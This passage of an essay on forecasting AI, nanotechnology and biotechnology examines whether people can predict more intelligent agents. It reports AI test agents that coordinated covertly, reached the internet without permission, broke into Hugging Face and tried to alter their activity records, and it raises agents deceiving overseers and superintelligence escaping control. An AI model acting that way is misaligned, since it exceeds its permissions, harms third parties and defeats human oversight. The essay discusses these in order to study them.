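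Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do have a better record. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting the scores of the best language models. They fitted each method to older models, then compared its predictions for newer ones with the real results for 38 models. The best method estimated a model's general ability from its release date alone, by extending a straight line, and converted that estimate into a test score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points. A method based on the computing power used in training, with users' ratings as the measure of general ability, was off by about 20. The release date is apparently a proxy for everything that improves from month to month.

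They then forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks AI systems to fix real faults in software. They predicted 54 per cent for models with simple tools and 87 per cent for models with the best tools. Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a little under the higher forecast. The gap between the two forecasts matters because a forecaster who predicts the models correctly can still be wrong about what people will get them to do. In the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, one earlier model scored about 33 per cent with their simple tools, while the same model scored 62 per cent with someone else's more elaborate software.

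A trend can also change speed. Chan and colleagues report that METR's measure of task length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Over two years, the first rate gives an elevenfold increase and the second a 256-fold one. Someone who extended the old trend would have correctly predicted growth but underestimated the increase by a factor of more than twenty. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which fits this case but not Good's. Extending the faster trend suggests that AI systems will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though the trend could change again before then.

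### Ability and behaviour

All of these trends concern what AI systems can do. Test scores and task lengths have risen for years, so forecasters can extrapolate them. There is rarely a comparable measure of how systems will use their abilities, and forecasters have done worse there. For example, experts failed to anticipate that training a model on insecure code would make it praise the enslavement of humans.

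In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

A forecaster would have known from trends in hacking ability that such agents might be able to break into a company. She might also have expected them to seek internet access, because of instrumental convergence. But she could not have predicted from either that they would build a message board or choose that company. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that the best systems would score between 55 and 66 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by January 2026. They could have been exactly right without foreseeing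 any of this.

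## How nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI together add uncertainty

Pimpale and colleagues forecast only how AI systems would score on tests. But many writers expect powerful AI to arrive alongside powerful nanotechnology and biotechnology. Forecasting that world requires predicting both how each field will develop and how the three will change one another.

Roco and Bainbridge (2002) gave the hopeful version of this thesis in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. They argued that concentrated effort in the early decades of this century could unify science and bring together nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and new technologies based on the study of the mind. With proper attention to ethics and society's needs, this could greatly improve human abilities and the nation's productivity. They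 based this argument on the unity of nature. For example, a strand of DNA is about two nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, so a tool that works on matter at that scale can also work on genes. Their thesis is hard to test as a forecast because they claimed only that concentrated effort could achieve these results.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had already drawn a much darker conclusion from a similar list in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might all copy themselves. One self-copying robot or engineered virus can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas individuals or small groups might be able to misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone.

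Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, described overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and "robotics", his term for AI in all its forms. He expected genetics to let people reprogram their bodies, nanotechnology to let them rebuild their bodies and everything else molecule by molecule, and AI to matter most. He also expected each wave to solve problems left by the one before and to bring new dangers.

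In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed biology as one of four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, alongside computers, networks and close links between people and computers. He thought having several routes was another reason to be confident that it would happen. But he noted that every route except biology depends on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, three of the four could fail together.

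Even if the extra routes make a singularity more likely, they also make it harder to predict what form it will take. Someone who expects a superhuman mind to arise by one of four routes doesn't know whether it will be a machine, a network or an altered person.

### Where the technologies stand in 2026

Mature molecular manufacturing would use machines called assemblers to build things molecule by molecule, following instructions. A general assembler could make nearly any product, including another assembler. Joy reports that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, expected anything assemblers made to cost no more than wood.

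Nobody has built a machine that can make objects such as chairs to order, atom by atom. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by moving 35 xenon atoms one by one, which showed that people could place single atoms, but a chair contains more than 10^26 atoms. Living cells come closer, since they assemble proteins from genetic instructions and copy themselves, but they can't make a chair to order.

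Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. In 2006 Kurzweil expected the most important breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025. According to Nautilus, his 2024 book predicts that people will master atom-by-atom placement in the 2030s and "print" furniture, hot meals and human organs. In an extract from the same book, Kurzweil also expects nanoscale medical robots in the 2030s. These forecasts are not much use for planning because their dates have moved back about as fast as the years have passed.

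Joy changed his mind about nanotechnology twice before he wrote. In the 1980s Drexler's work convinced him that it was coming. Physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical, and he changed his mind again. His main uncertainty was therefore higher-order, about which account of the physics to believe.

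Progress in applying AI to biology is easier to see. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on DNA sequences to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. One of these used a protein from a distantly related virus to package its DNA.

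This is a small example of technological convergence, and it looks a little like Vingean uncertainty, since the researchers knew their goal but not which genomes would achieve it. But about 19 in 20 designs failed, so nobody could have been confident that any particular one would work.

Kurzweil (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, predicts that AI will combine with biotechnology to defeat degenerative diseases this decade. Doctors still could not cure Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease in 2026, so cures would have to come very quickly.

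### Would one technology bring the other?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom considered superintelligence and mature molecular manufacturing the two most important technologies to come. He thought it was an open question which would arrive first, but believed either would fairly soon lead to the other.

A superintelligence might produce nanotechnology, since the remaining obstacles would mostly be design problems. Nanotechnology might also lead to superintelligence, but that argument takes more steps. Assemblers could build computers more powerful than the human brain. Programmers might then create intelligence with methods such as neural networks, which learn instead of following hand-written rules. Otherwise, they might copy outstanding human brains into computers and run the copies faster.

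Bostrom guessed that neural networks or similar methods would succeed soon after the hardware was good enough, perhaps within only a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. If the software turned out to be very hard, the first superintelligences might be copied brains. If copying brains was impossible too, superintelligence would take longer to arrive.

Other people in the same discussion gave reasons to doubt that hardware would be enough. Chislenko supposed that programmers could already reproduce the intelligence of a small insect, and wrote that with a million times more memory and speed, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Vinge described a future in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that increasing the power from a million units to a trillion would make software only twice as effective. He didn't claim that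 this was true, but he offered it as the most likely reason for the singularity not to happen.

Bostrom was right to favour neural networks, which have since improved enormously on chips from ordinary factories, without nanotechnological assemblers. His claim that assemblers would lead to superintelligence therefore remains untested, and may never be tested if superintelligence comes first.

If only nanotechnology arrived, he expected very fast progress by the standards of 1998 but no singularity, because designing complicated machines and medical devices would still be extremely difficult. He thought several years would pass before most things were made by nanotechnology.

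Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity in this case, but for a gloomier reason. He expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. In 1993 he had described a world without superhuman minds as having "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He and Bostrom therefore disagreed about whether progress would be fast or slow in the decades after nanotechnology.

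Bostrom thought superintelligence alone might still cause a singularity. The Earth would not become a giant computer within days, but important parts of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if thoughts and experiences count as important parts. A forecaster who watched only factories and buildings could miss most of the change.

### Which technology comes first

The order in which these technologies will arrive is uncertain, and Kurzweil has reversed his own forecast of it. In 2006 he expected full nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029. He has kept the date for AI, but now expects atom-by-atom manufacturing in the 2030s.

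The order in which these technologies arrive affects which defences people need first. In 2006 Kurzweil wanted defences against dangerous nanotechnology in place during the late 2010s. He thought people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, which is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, whereas "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". People who prepared for the order he originally expected would have built defences against the wrong technology first.

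The order could also affect what the new minds want. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than creating artificial intelligence, but he worried that amplifying a few people would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be much more benign, but people start with some concern for one another, and a new mind might have none.

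If Bostrom was right that assemblers and superintelligence would each soon lead to the other, a forecaster interested in the year 2200 could perhaps ignore which came first, except that people might make irreversible choices in the years between. Vinge imagined two countries racing to build the first superintelligence, each spying on the other with ever better technology and convinced that coming first means final victory. In the last hours they would take very large risks. A country that already had assemblers would enter such a race with different weapons and fears.

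### Combinations nobody has studied

A forecaster could know a lot about each technology and still know little about their combinations. Suppose each of the three fields produces ten new capabilities. That gives 30 capabilities to study separately, 300 pairs from different fields, and 1,000 combinations of one from each field. Most of these combinations would probably be useless or harmless, but someone would have to study them to find out which.

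Safety studies would also need people with different training. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that people specialise as knowledge grows, so projects that combine many fields need specialists in each. He thought this would make it hard for a small group to get far ahead of everyone else. But safety research faces the same difficulty, because a toxicologist may not know what a new AI design tool can do, and its programmers may know nothing about toxicology.

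Joy thought that many unpleasant surprises come from interactions and feedback between the parts of complex systems. His examples were the overuse of antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria, and the use of the insecticide DDT, which led to resistant mosquitoes. But antibiotic resistance was not a complete surprise, because Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in 1945. People can sometimes predict these interactions, and then their mistake is to ignore the warning.

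### Less time to notice mistakes

In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. The delay was frustrating, but it gave the trial time to show that the vaccine worked.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected delays like this to slow down even a superintelligence. In Hanson's discussion, More argued that it would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought physical changes would take time unless full nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

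Someone with general assemblers would not need to build a new factory for each product or wait for suppliers. Vinge thought that new technologies would be so much better than old ones, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them even if they had invested heavily in older equipment. If he was right, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that customers slow down the effects of AI.

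Self-copying machines could leave even less time. If a gram of them doubled every hour, there would be about a tonne after 20 hours and about a million tonnes after 40. Inspectors who needed two days to confirm that something was wrong would be too late. This calculation ignores limits on energy and raw materials, which stop bacteria that can double in 20 minutes from growing at that rate for long. Drexler, whom Joy quotes, feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could eat almost anything and outcompete real ones.

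*The End of the World*, a page by a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, combines these worries. An AI working at electronic speed could move far beyond people before they could respond, nanotechnology would add a radical difference in size, and self-replication "completes the picture". The writer thinks the threat is real but is optimistic that solutions and countervailing forces exist. AI and nanotechnology would also speed up defences, so the time available to respond need not shrink as fast as the time available to cause damage, but forecasters don't know which will shrink faster.

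### A designer that nobody can model

So far people have chosen which technologies to build, and forecasters know a lot about people. Drug companies, for example, look for treatments that patients, insurers or governments will pay for. So a forecaster who doesn't know which molecules will work can still predict that companies will keep looking for better cancer drugs.

If a superintelligence chose what to build, knowledge of human customers might not help predict its choices. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, saying that if machines made all their own decisions, "we can't make any conjectures as to the results". This claim is too strong if people know the machines' goals, because they could then predict some results without predicting each step, as they can with a chess master who is trying to win or a driver heading to the airport. If people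 don't know the goals, the claim is close to the truth.

Unlike the other problems, this one would remain after further study of the technologies. Even with a complete list of what assemblers could make, forecasters would know the agent's options but not which one it would choose. The more options there were, the harder the choice would be to guess.

A single designer can also make many forecasts wrong at once. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 possible products a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2060. If a different company decides independently whether to build each one, there is about a 96 per cent chance that between 40 and 60 of the products will exist. If one agent will build either all of them or none, each product still has a 50 per cent chance, but the total will be 0 or 100, so the forecasters know far less about what the world will look like.

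### Two kinds of fifty per cent

A simpler example shows what higher-order uncertainty changes. One forecaster has a coin that she knows to be fair, so she gives heads a 50 per cent chance. Another has a coin that is biased, but she doesn't know which way. She has two models of it. On one, heads comes up 90 per cent of the time, and on the other 10 per cent. She thinks the models are equally likely, so her chance of heads on the first toss is

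0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The two forecasters agree about the first toss, and there is no reason for them to bet differently on it. Suppose it then comes up heads. The first forecaster has learned nothing about her coin. The second should now think that the 90 per cent model is nine times as likely as the other, because it made heads nine times as likely. Her chance of heads on the next toss becomes

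0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

| Forecast | Fair coin | Mix of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads again after one head | 50% | 82% |
| Heads again after two heads | 50% | 89% |
| Ten heads in a row, forecast before the first toss | 0.1% | 17% |

Higher-order uncertainty therefore makes extreme runs far more likely, but it also lets people learn from earlier results. Suppose ten towns want to release an engineered organism to clean up their rivers, and each release will either work or do damage. If success in each town is like a toss of the fair coin, the towns learn nothing from one another's results. If it is like the mix, a failure in the first town lowers the chance of success in the next to 18 per cent.

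If all ten towns release the organism on the same day, they can expect five successes and five failures in either case. If they go one at a time and stop after the first failure, the mix gives about three successes and 0.8 failures on average, while the fair coin gives one of each. Waiting for results improves the ratio of successes to failures only when there is a model to learn about. Technological convergence can remove this benefit by making everything happen at once.

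People can't learn by trial and error from an event that can't be repeated. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy recounts that Edward Teller's early calculation suggested this could happen, and that a revised one reduced the chance to three in a million. Teller later said that he had ruled out the possibility entirely. The physicists had to improve their calculations because a single failed test could have destroyed the world.

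The chance that the calculation was wrong could easily have been larger than the chance of ignition it gave. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of a serious error in the physics, and a 10 per cent chance that the atmosphere would ignite if there was one. That alone gives a risk of one in a thousand, more than 300 times the calculated risk. A physicist could reduce this risk by having others check the work, but could not work out its size from the result of the calculation.

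The size of the uncertainty can itself be uncertain. Suppose a forecaster has two models of the coin and thinks them equally likely. If they give heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time, seeing one head should raise her forecast of another from 50 to 82 per cent. If they give heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time, it should raise her forecast only to 52 per cent. If she doesn't know how far apart the models should be, she doesn't know how much one result should change her mind. Forecasts of converging technologies are often like this, because there have been so few cases from which to judge how wrong the models tend to be.

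### Outcomes that receive no probability

Unawareness is worse because evidence can't correct it in the usual way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to a model in which a certain engineered organism spreads out of control, then sees a result that is 100 times as likely under this model as under her others. Her probability for the model should rise to about 50 per cent. But if she never thought of the model, she has no probability for it to update. She will divide the whole 100 per cent among the models on her list and may become very confident in the best of them, even though it is wrong.

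She could assign a 10 per cent probability to "something I haven't thought of". This stops her from becoming certain, but she still doesn't know which results would support the unknown possibility, so she can't calculate how much to raise its probability.

When nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI converge, people overlook some possible scenarios that they could find by searching systematically. Mitchell Porter, another contributor to Hanson's discussion, suggested listing the assumptions on which singularity scenarios differ and making a grid with one axis for each. Every empty cell would be a kind of scenario that nobody had developed. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells, and anyone could go through the empty ones. Vinge remarked that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

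The grid covers only the questions that people have thought to ask. When chemists introduced the refrigerant gases that later damaged the ozone layer, they wanted to know whether the gases were poisonous or flammable. A grid with those two axes would have left out damage to the ozone layer.

Biologists had mostly thought of self-copying in terms of DNA and its relatives, but Joy describes the discovery that a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, could speed up its own copying. The biologist Stuart Kauffman commented that this might point to a much wider range of self-copying molecules. A safety rule that dealt only with DNA would not have covered such molecules.

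A more intelligent designer makes the results of combining these technologies harder to predict. People who combine technologies by accident will only sometimes come across a possibility that nobody listed. An agent that searches everything possible for the best option will choose one that nobody listed if it is better. If the agent has an opponent, it also has a reason to prefer unlisted options, because the opponent won't have prepared for them.

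Not every gap in a forecaster's list of possibilities matters, though. If there are a hundred ways to produce cheap electricity and she has thought of only ten, she may still predict cheap electricity correctly, because the methods she missed lead to the same result.

### Do all paths lead to the same place?

Some people could argue that convergence makes the distant future easier to predict. If every technology improves until it reaches a physical limit, the result won't depend on who developed it or in what order. Engineers in different countries, for example, have arrived at much the same shape for airliners because all airliners have to fly through the same air.

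In the same discussion, Broderick suspected that none of the lessons of history might guide people after the middle of this century, except perhaps game theory and the laws of physics. Bostrom's claim that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each soon lead to the other also supports the narrowing argument, since it implies that two apparently different paths would converge.

Joy reports a forecast by Moravec that uses competition to narrow the range of possible futures. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to what happened when a land bridge joined North and South America and northern mammals displaced nearly all the southern marsupials. But opossums survived, and today they live as far north as Canada. Moravec also accepted that governments could tax the robots and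 support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The outcome therefore depends on how much competition people, or whoever is in charge, allow.

Physical limits are more useful for predicting how well a technology can work than what people will do with it. Two equally good printing presses may print very different books. A general assembler's output would be much harder to predict than that of a car factory, which we can expect to make cars. So as the technologies approach their limits, forecasts of cost and performance should become more reliable, while forecasts of products become less so.

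The limits also don't show when anyone will reach them. If progress levelled off, as Vinge feared, the world might stay far below them for thousands of years, and it might never get any closer if a replicator ate all the plants.

Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, each set of values leads to its own end state, and all of these states could lie at the same physical limits. A universe full of park benches and one full of pleasure might contain the same amount of matter and use it equally efficiently. If Vinge was right that an amplified person and a mind built from scratch would probably want different things, the order in which the technologies arrive could determine which of these universes comes about.

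## Whether a less intelligent observer can predict a more intelligent agent

A forecaster who knew everything about the new technologies would still have to predict what the minds choosing among them would do. Vinge's principle holds that she can't do this exactly, but the argument for it so far relies mainly on chess. Yampolskiy tried to prove the principle.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy uses "unpredictability" for people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof, written in 2019, assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

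1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The supposition in Yampolskiy's proof has to be that someone can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions, because anybody might guess a few of them. Rejecting it shows only that nobody can predict every decision correctly. A forecaster who was right 999 times in 1,000 would not disprove that. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. But his proof doesn't show how much better, so it allows for a forecaster who is wrong once a year or one who is wrong nearly every time.

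The step from predicting to deciding is mostly sound, because someone who knows what a superintelligence would do in his position can do the same thing, unless he finishes the prediction too late to act on it.

The step from making the same decisions to being equally intelligent is much weaker. If Deep Blue always plays the same move in the same position, a novice with a copy on his laptop can predict its moves perfectly by running the copy, and he could win tournaments by playing them. Nobody would call him a great chess player. We could say that the novice and his laptop together are as good as Deep Blue, but then Deep Blue would no longer be better than every person. The proof therefore works only for an observer who predicts without help, which forecasters rarely do.

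Predicting a superintelligence by running a copy of it would be hard. The copy would need the same information as the original, including anything the original had read recently. It would also have to run faster or start earlier to reach a decision before the original did. A copy of a dangerous superintelligence would be dangerous too.

Extra time can also make up for lower ability, but a prediction has to be ready before the event, and a machine that thinks faster than people could act before they finish predicting.

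Predicting only some of an agent's decisions is much easier than predicting all of them. A hospital receptionist who has seen a surgeon operate on 200 patients with a ruptured appendix can predict the surgeon's decision about the next one, and could even make it herself, without understanding it. She could do neither if the patient also had a rare blood disorder, and unusual decisions like that may matter more.

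### A better model of the world

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the proof in terms of world models. A world model is an agent's internal picture of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. More intelligent agents have better world models. To predict a more intelligent agent, an observer would have to use her worse model to accurately reproduce what the agent's better model does, and the essay treats this as a contradiction. Unlike Yampolskiy's version, this one also applies to small differences in intelligence.

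However, a model that is better overall isn't necessarily better about everything. A meteorologist understands the weather far better than her husband does, but he may be very good at predicting whether she will take an umbrella just from knowing some of her habits.

The essay also considers an observer whose model is worse but simpler or quicker to run. According to the essay, complex environments reward speed and efficiency as well as accuracy, so a more intelligent agent probably wastes less effort too. Artificial neural networks are also already much faster than people. These are good reasons to think such an observer is unlikely, but the essay treats one as conceivable, so it doesn't prove that a less intelligent observer could never predict a more intelligent agent.

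Yampolskiy suggests a simple estimate of how much an agent will surprise an observer, in which surprise is proportional to the difference in their intelligence. This can't be right in general, because RandomBlue's moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, although RandomBlue plays much worse.

### What no program can check

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas about computer programs in general. One is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It grew out of Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will stop or run forever.

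Turing proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and makes the answer wrong, by running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping otherwise. Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever prints the word "yes".

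Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in 2021. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the argument with an imaginary AI that runs another program and starts hurting people if that program stops. A checker that could tell whether any given AI is safe would also have to tell whether any given program stops, which no checker can do for every program.

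Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave like a calculator, because someone could write a program that does sums correctly only if some other program stops. Engineers still make reliable calculators, because they only need to check the program they are building, and they can choose one that is easy to check.

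They think AI systems are a harder case, since highly intelligent systems can probably run any program, as language models already can. They write that, strictly speaking, nobody can show that such a system is safe. That claim is too strong, because a computer that can run any program may have a printer that prints only digits, and we can be sure it will never print a letter. We can rule out some actions without predicting the rest, although the imaginary noughts-and-crosses program that turned its transistors into a radio shows how a machine might get around such a restriction.

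Rice's theorem also applies regardless of the observer's intelligence. Even a superintelligence couldn't write a checker that worked for every program, and the programs it failed on could be quite unintelligent. The theorem still allows forecasts about a limited period. Anyone can find out whether a program will print "yes" within its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

### Running every step and skipping the details

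Yampolskiy also uses computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if we can't find its state after a million steps much faster than by working through all of them. A coin that flips over once a minute is reducible, because we can work out which side will be up after a million flips without following each one.

An observer can still predict a computationally irreducible process, but only by working through its steps. An observer who knows the rules and has a computer ten times as fast as the process can get the result in a tenth of the time. A superintelligence would have no shortcut either and would have to work through the same steps.

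Israeli and Goldenfeld object in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that forecasters rarely want every detail. We can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where its molecules are. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

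Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and replaced each block with a single cell, which was 1 only if all three cells were 1. They found that the blocks follow rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both of its neighbours are 1. One step of rule 128 on the blocks exactly matches three steps of rule 146 on the original cells. For example, if nine neighbouring 1s fill three blocks, with 0s on both sides, rule 128 turns the three blocks from 111 into 010. Under rule 146, the run of nine 1s loses one cell at each end per step, so after three steps only its middle three are left. An observer can therefore predict what happens to the large solid areas and ignore the noise around them.

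Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description like this for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether finding one would take more computing power. The rules are less predictable than the number 240 suggests, because a coarse description can be as complicated as the original rule.

The most important case is rule 110, which is irreducible and can carry out any computation that any computer can. It never produces the sequence 01010, which can therefore appear only in the starting row. A coarse description that records only whether a block of five cells is 01010 is trivial to predict after one step, because the answer is always no. So it is possible to predict something about a system that can run any program, though this prediction is not very interesting. For some other questions about rule 110, no method can always find the answer.

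Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more useful example in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They studied a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. Its four-state coarse version correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure in the original by leaving every cell unchanged. They also argue that nearly all cellular automata have coarse descriptions at a large enough scale, but they support this with numerical evidence, not a proof.

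Ignoring small details may work less well for predicting intelligent agents than for predicting cellular automata. A cellular automaton applies the same rule everywhere regardless of the large-scale result, while an agent chooses details to bring about the result it wants. A planner can forecast a city's traffic without knowing what each driver will do, because most individual decisions make little difference. But the forecast fails if someone closes the only bridge. An agent that wanted to stop the traffic would look for that bridge, and a forecaster who ignored small details would fail to predict the closure.

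### Forecasting a computation that is too long to run

People also make sensible guesses about calculations they haven't done. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed a theory of how to do this well. They point out that someone who knows what program a computer is running can be unsure of its output for two reasons. She may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may not have had time to work out the answer, as when the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. More thinking would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

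Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the digit. It requires a statement's logical consequences to be at least as probable as the statement itself. If the digit is even, that fact is a logical consequence of 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a market, where a share in a mathematical statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which she will buy or sell its share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. Roughly, her prices are good if no trader who uses a reasonably quick method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from her.

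For example, suppose she buys and sells shares of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents each, for digits nobody can quickly predict. A trader could sell her a share for each n. About one in ten would be worth a dollar, so he would make an average of 10 cents per share, and his profit would keep growing. To stop him, she has to lower her price towards 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable algorithm that meets this standard. It learns to predict the results of long calculations well before they finish, by observing shorter ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives an example closer to predicting a superior mind. Suppose a brilliant mathematician such as Srinivasa Ramanujan keeps producing conjectures that are hard to prove but always turn out to be true. The algorithm learns to give his new conjectures high probabilities long before it can check them, even though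 it could not have thought of them itself.

The algorithm isn't a practical forecasting tool. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses resources inefficiently and that its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The theory also allows occasional mistakes, because it only prevents losses from growing without limit. An agent that wanted to deceive people could make a hundred true claims and then a false one, which might do serious harm if people had let the agent run their power stations by then.

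### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some forecasts depend on discoveries that nobody has made. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this makes the future course of history unpredictable. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we can't predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow. He concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. He was arguing against what he called historicism, of which he considered Marxism an example.

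Popper's argument for the claim about knowledge resembles Yampolskiy's proof. A chemist who could describe next year's new drug in full would already have discovered it. Popper granted that this short argument wasn't a logical proof, but he had written a separate proof, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. In his summary of that proof, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "by scientific methods, its own future results".

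Popper's limit on predicting one's own discoveries doesn't depend on any difference in intelligence, so it would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us. But it doesn't rule out predicting someone else's discoveries. A mathematics teacher can predict exactly what a pupil will find next week by doing the exercise first, and a superintelligence might predict human discoveries in the same way.

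We can also often predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. An astronomer can predict that a new telescope will find thousands of asteroids without knowing where any of them are. We would then know roughly how many asteroids the catalogue will list, but not whether one of them will hit the Earth.

Popper's argument also moves too quickly from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history, because knowledge may strongly influence history without influencing all of it equally. Demographers can estimate how many 40-year-olds there will be in 2050, because all of those people had been born by 2010. A new disease could upset the estimate, but most new knowledge would not. An article on Mises Wire mentions another objection, that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable events, and Popper's argument is less effective against forecasts of tendencies. After a singularity,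 however, discoveries would probably come much faster and affect more quantities.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Most forecasters will have no copy of the agent and won't know its rules, but they may have a record of what it has done. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much forecasters can learn from such a record.

One analysis assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, which represents what would happen if someone changed part of the world. The agent makes the decision that is best under its model, according to a measure of success that the observer can also see. An agent is "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. Grounding could be a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment.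 The observer has seen the results of every possible decision in the old environment but can't see the model, and she wants to predict what the agent will do in a new one.

The agent is weakly predictable in the new environment if the observer can prove that there is at least one decision it won't make. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if she can rule out the dangerous decisions.

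Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure has two levels, also labelled 0 and 1, and affects whether the treatments work. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

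Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The observer can't tell the types apart, but she knows how often each combination of blood pressure and result occurs under each treatment. Two models fit everything she has seen, and the AI could be using either. The table gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
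|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| **Success rate** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Under either model, the AI should choose treatment 1 for ordinary patients, because it works for 60 per cent of them and treatment 0 works for only 40 per cent. Once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, while an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The observer can't find out whether the AI will switch by watching it choose treatments for ordinary patients, however long she watches.

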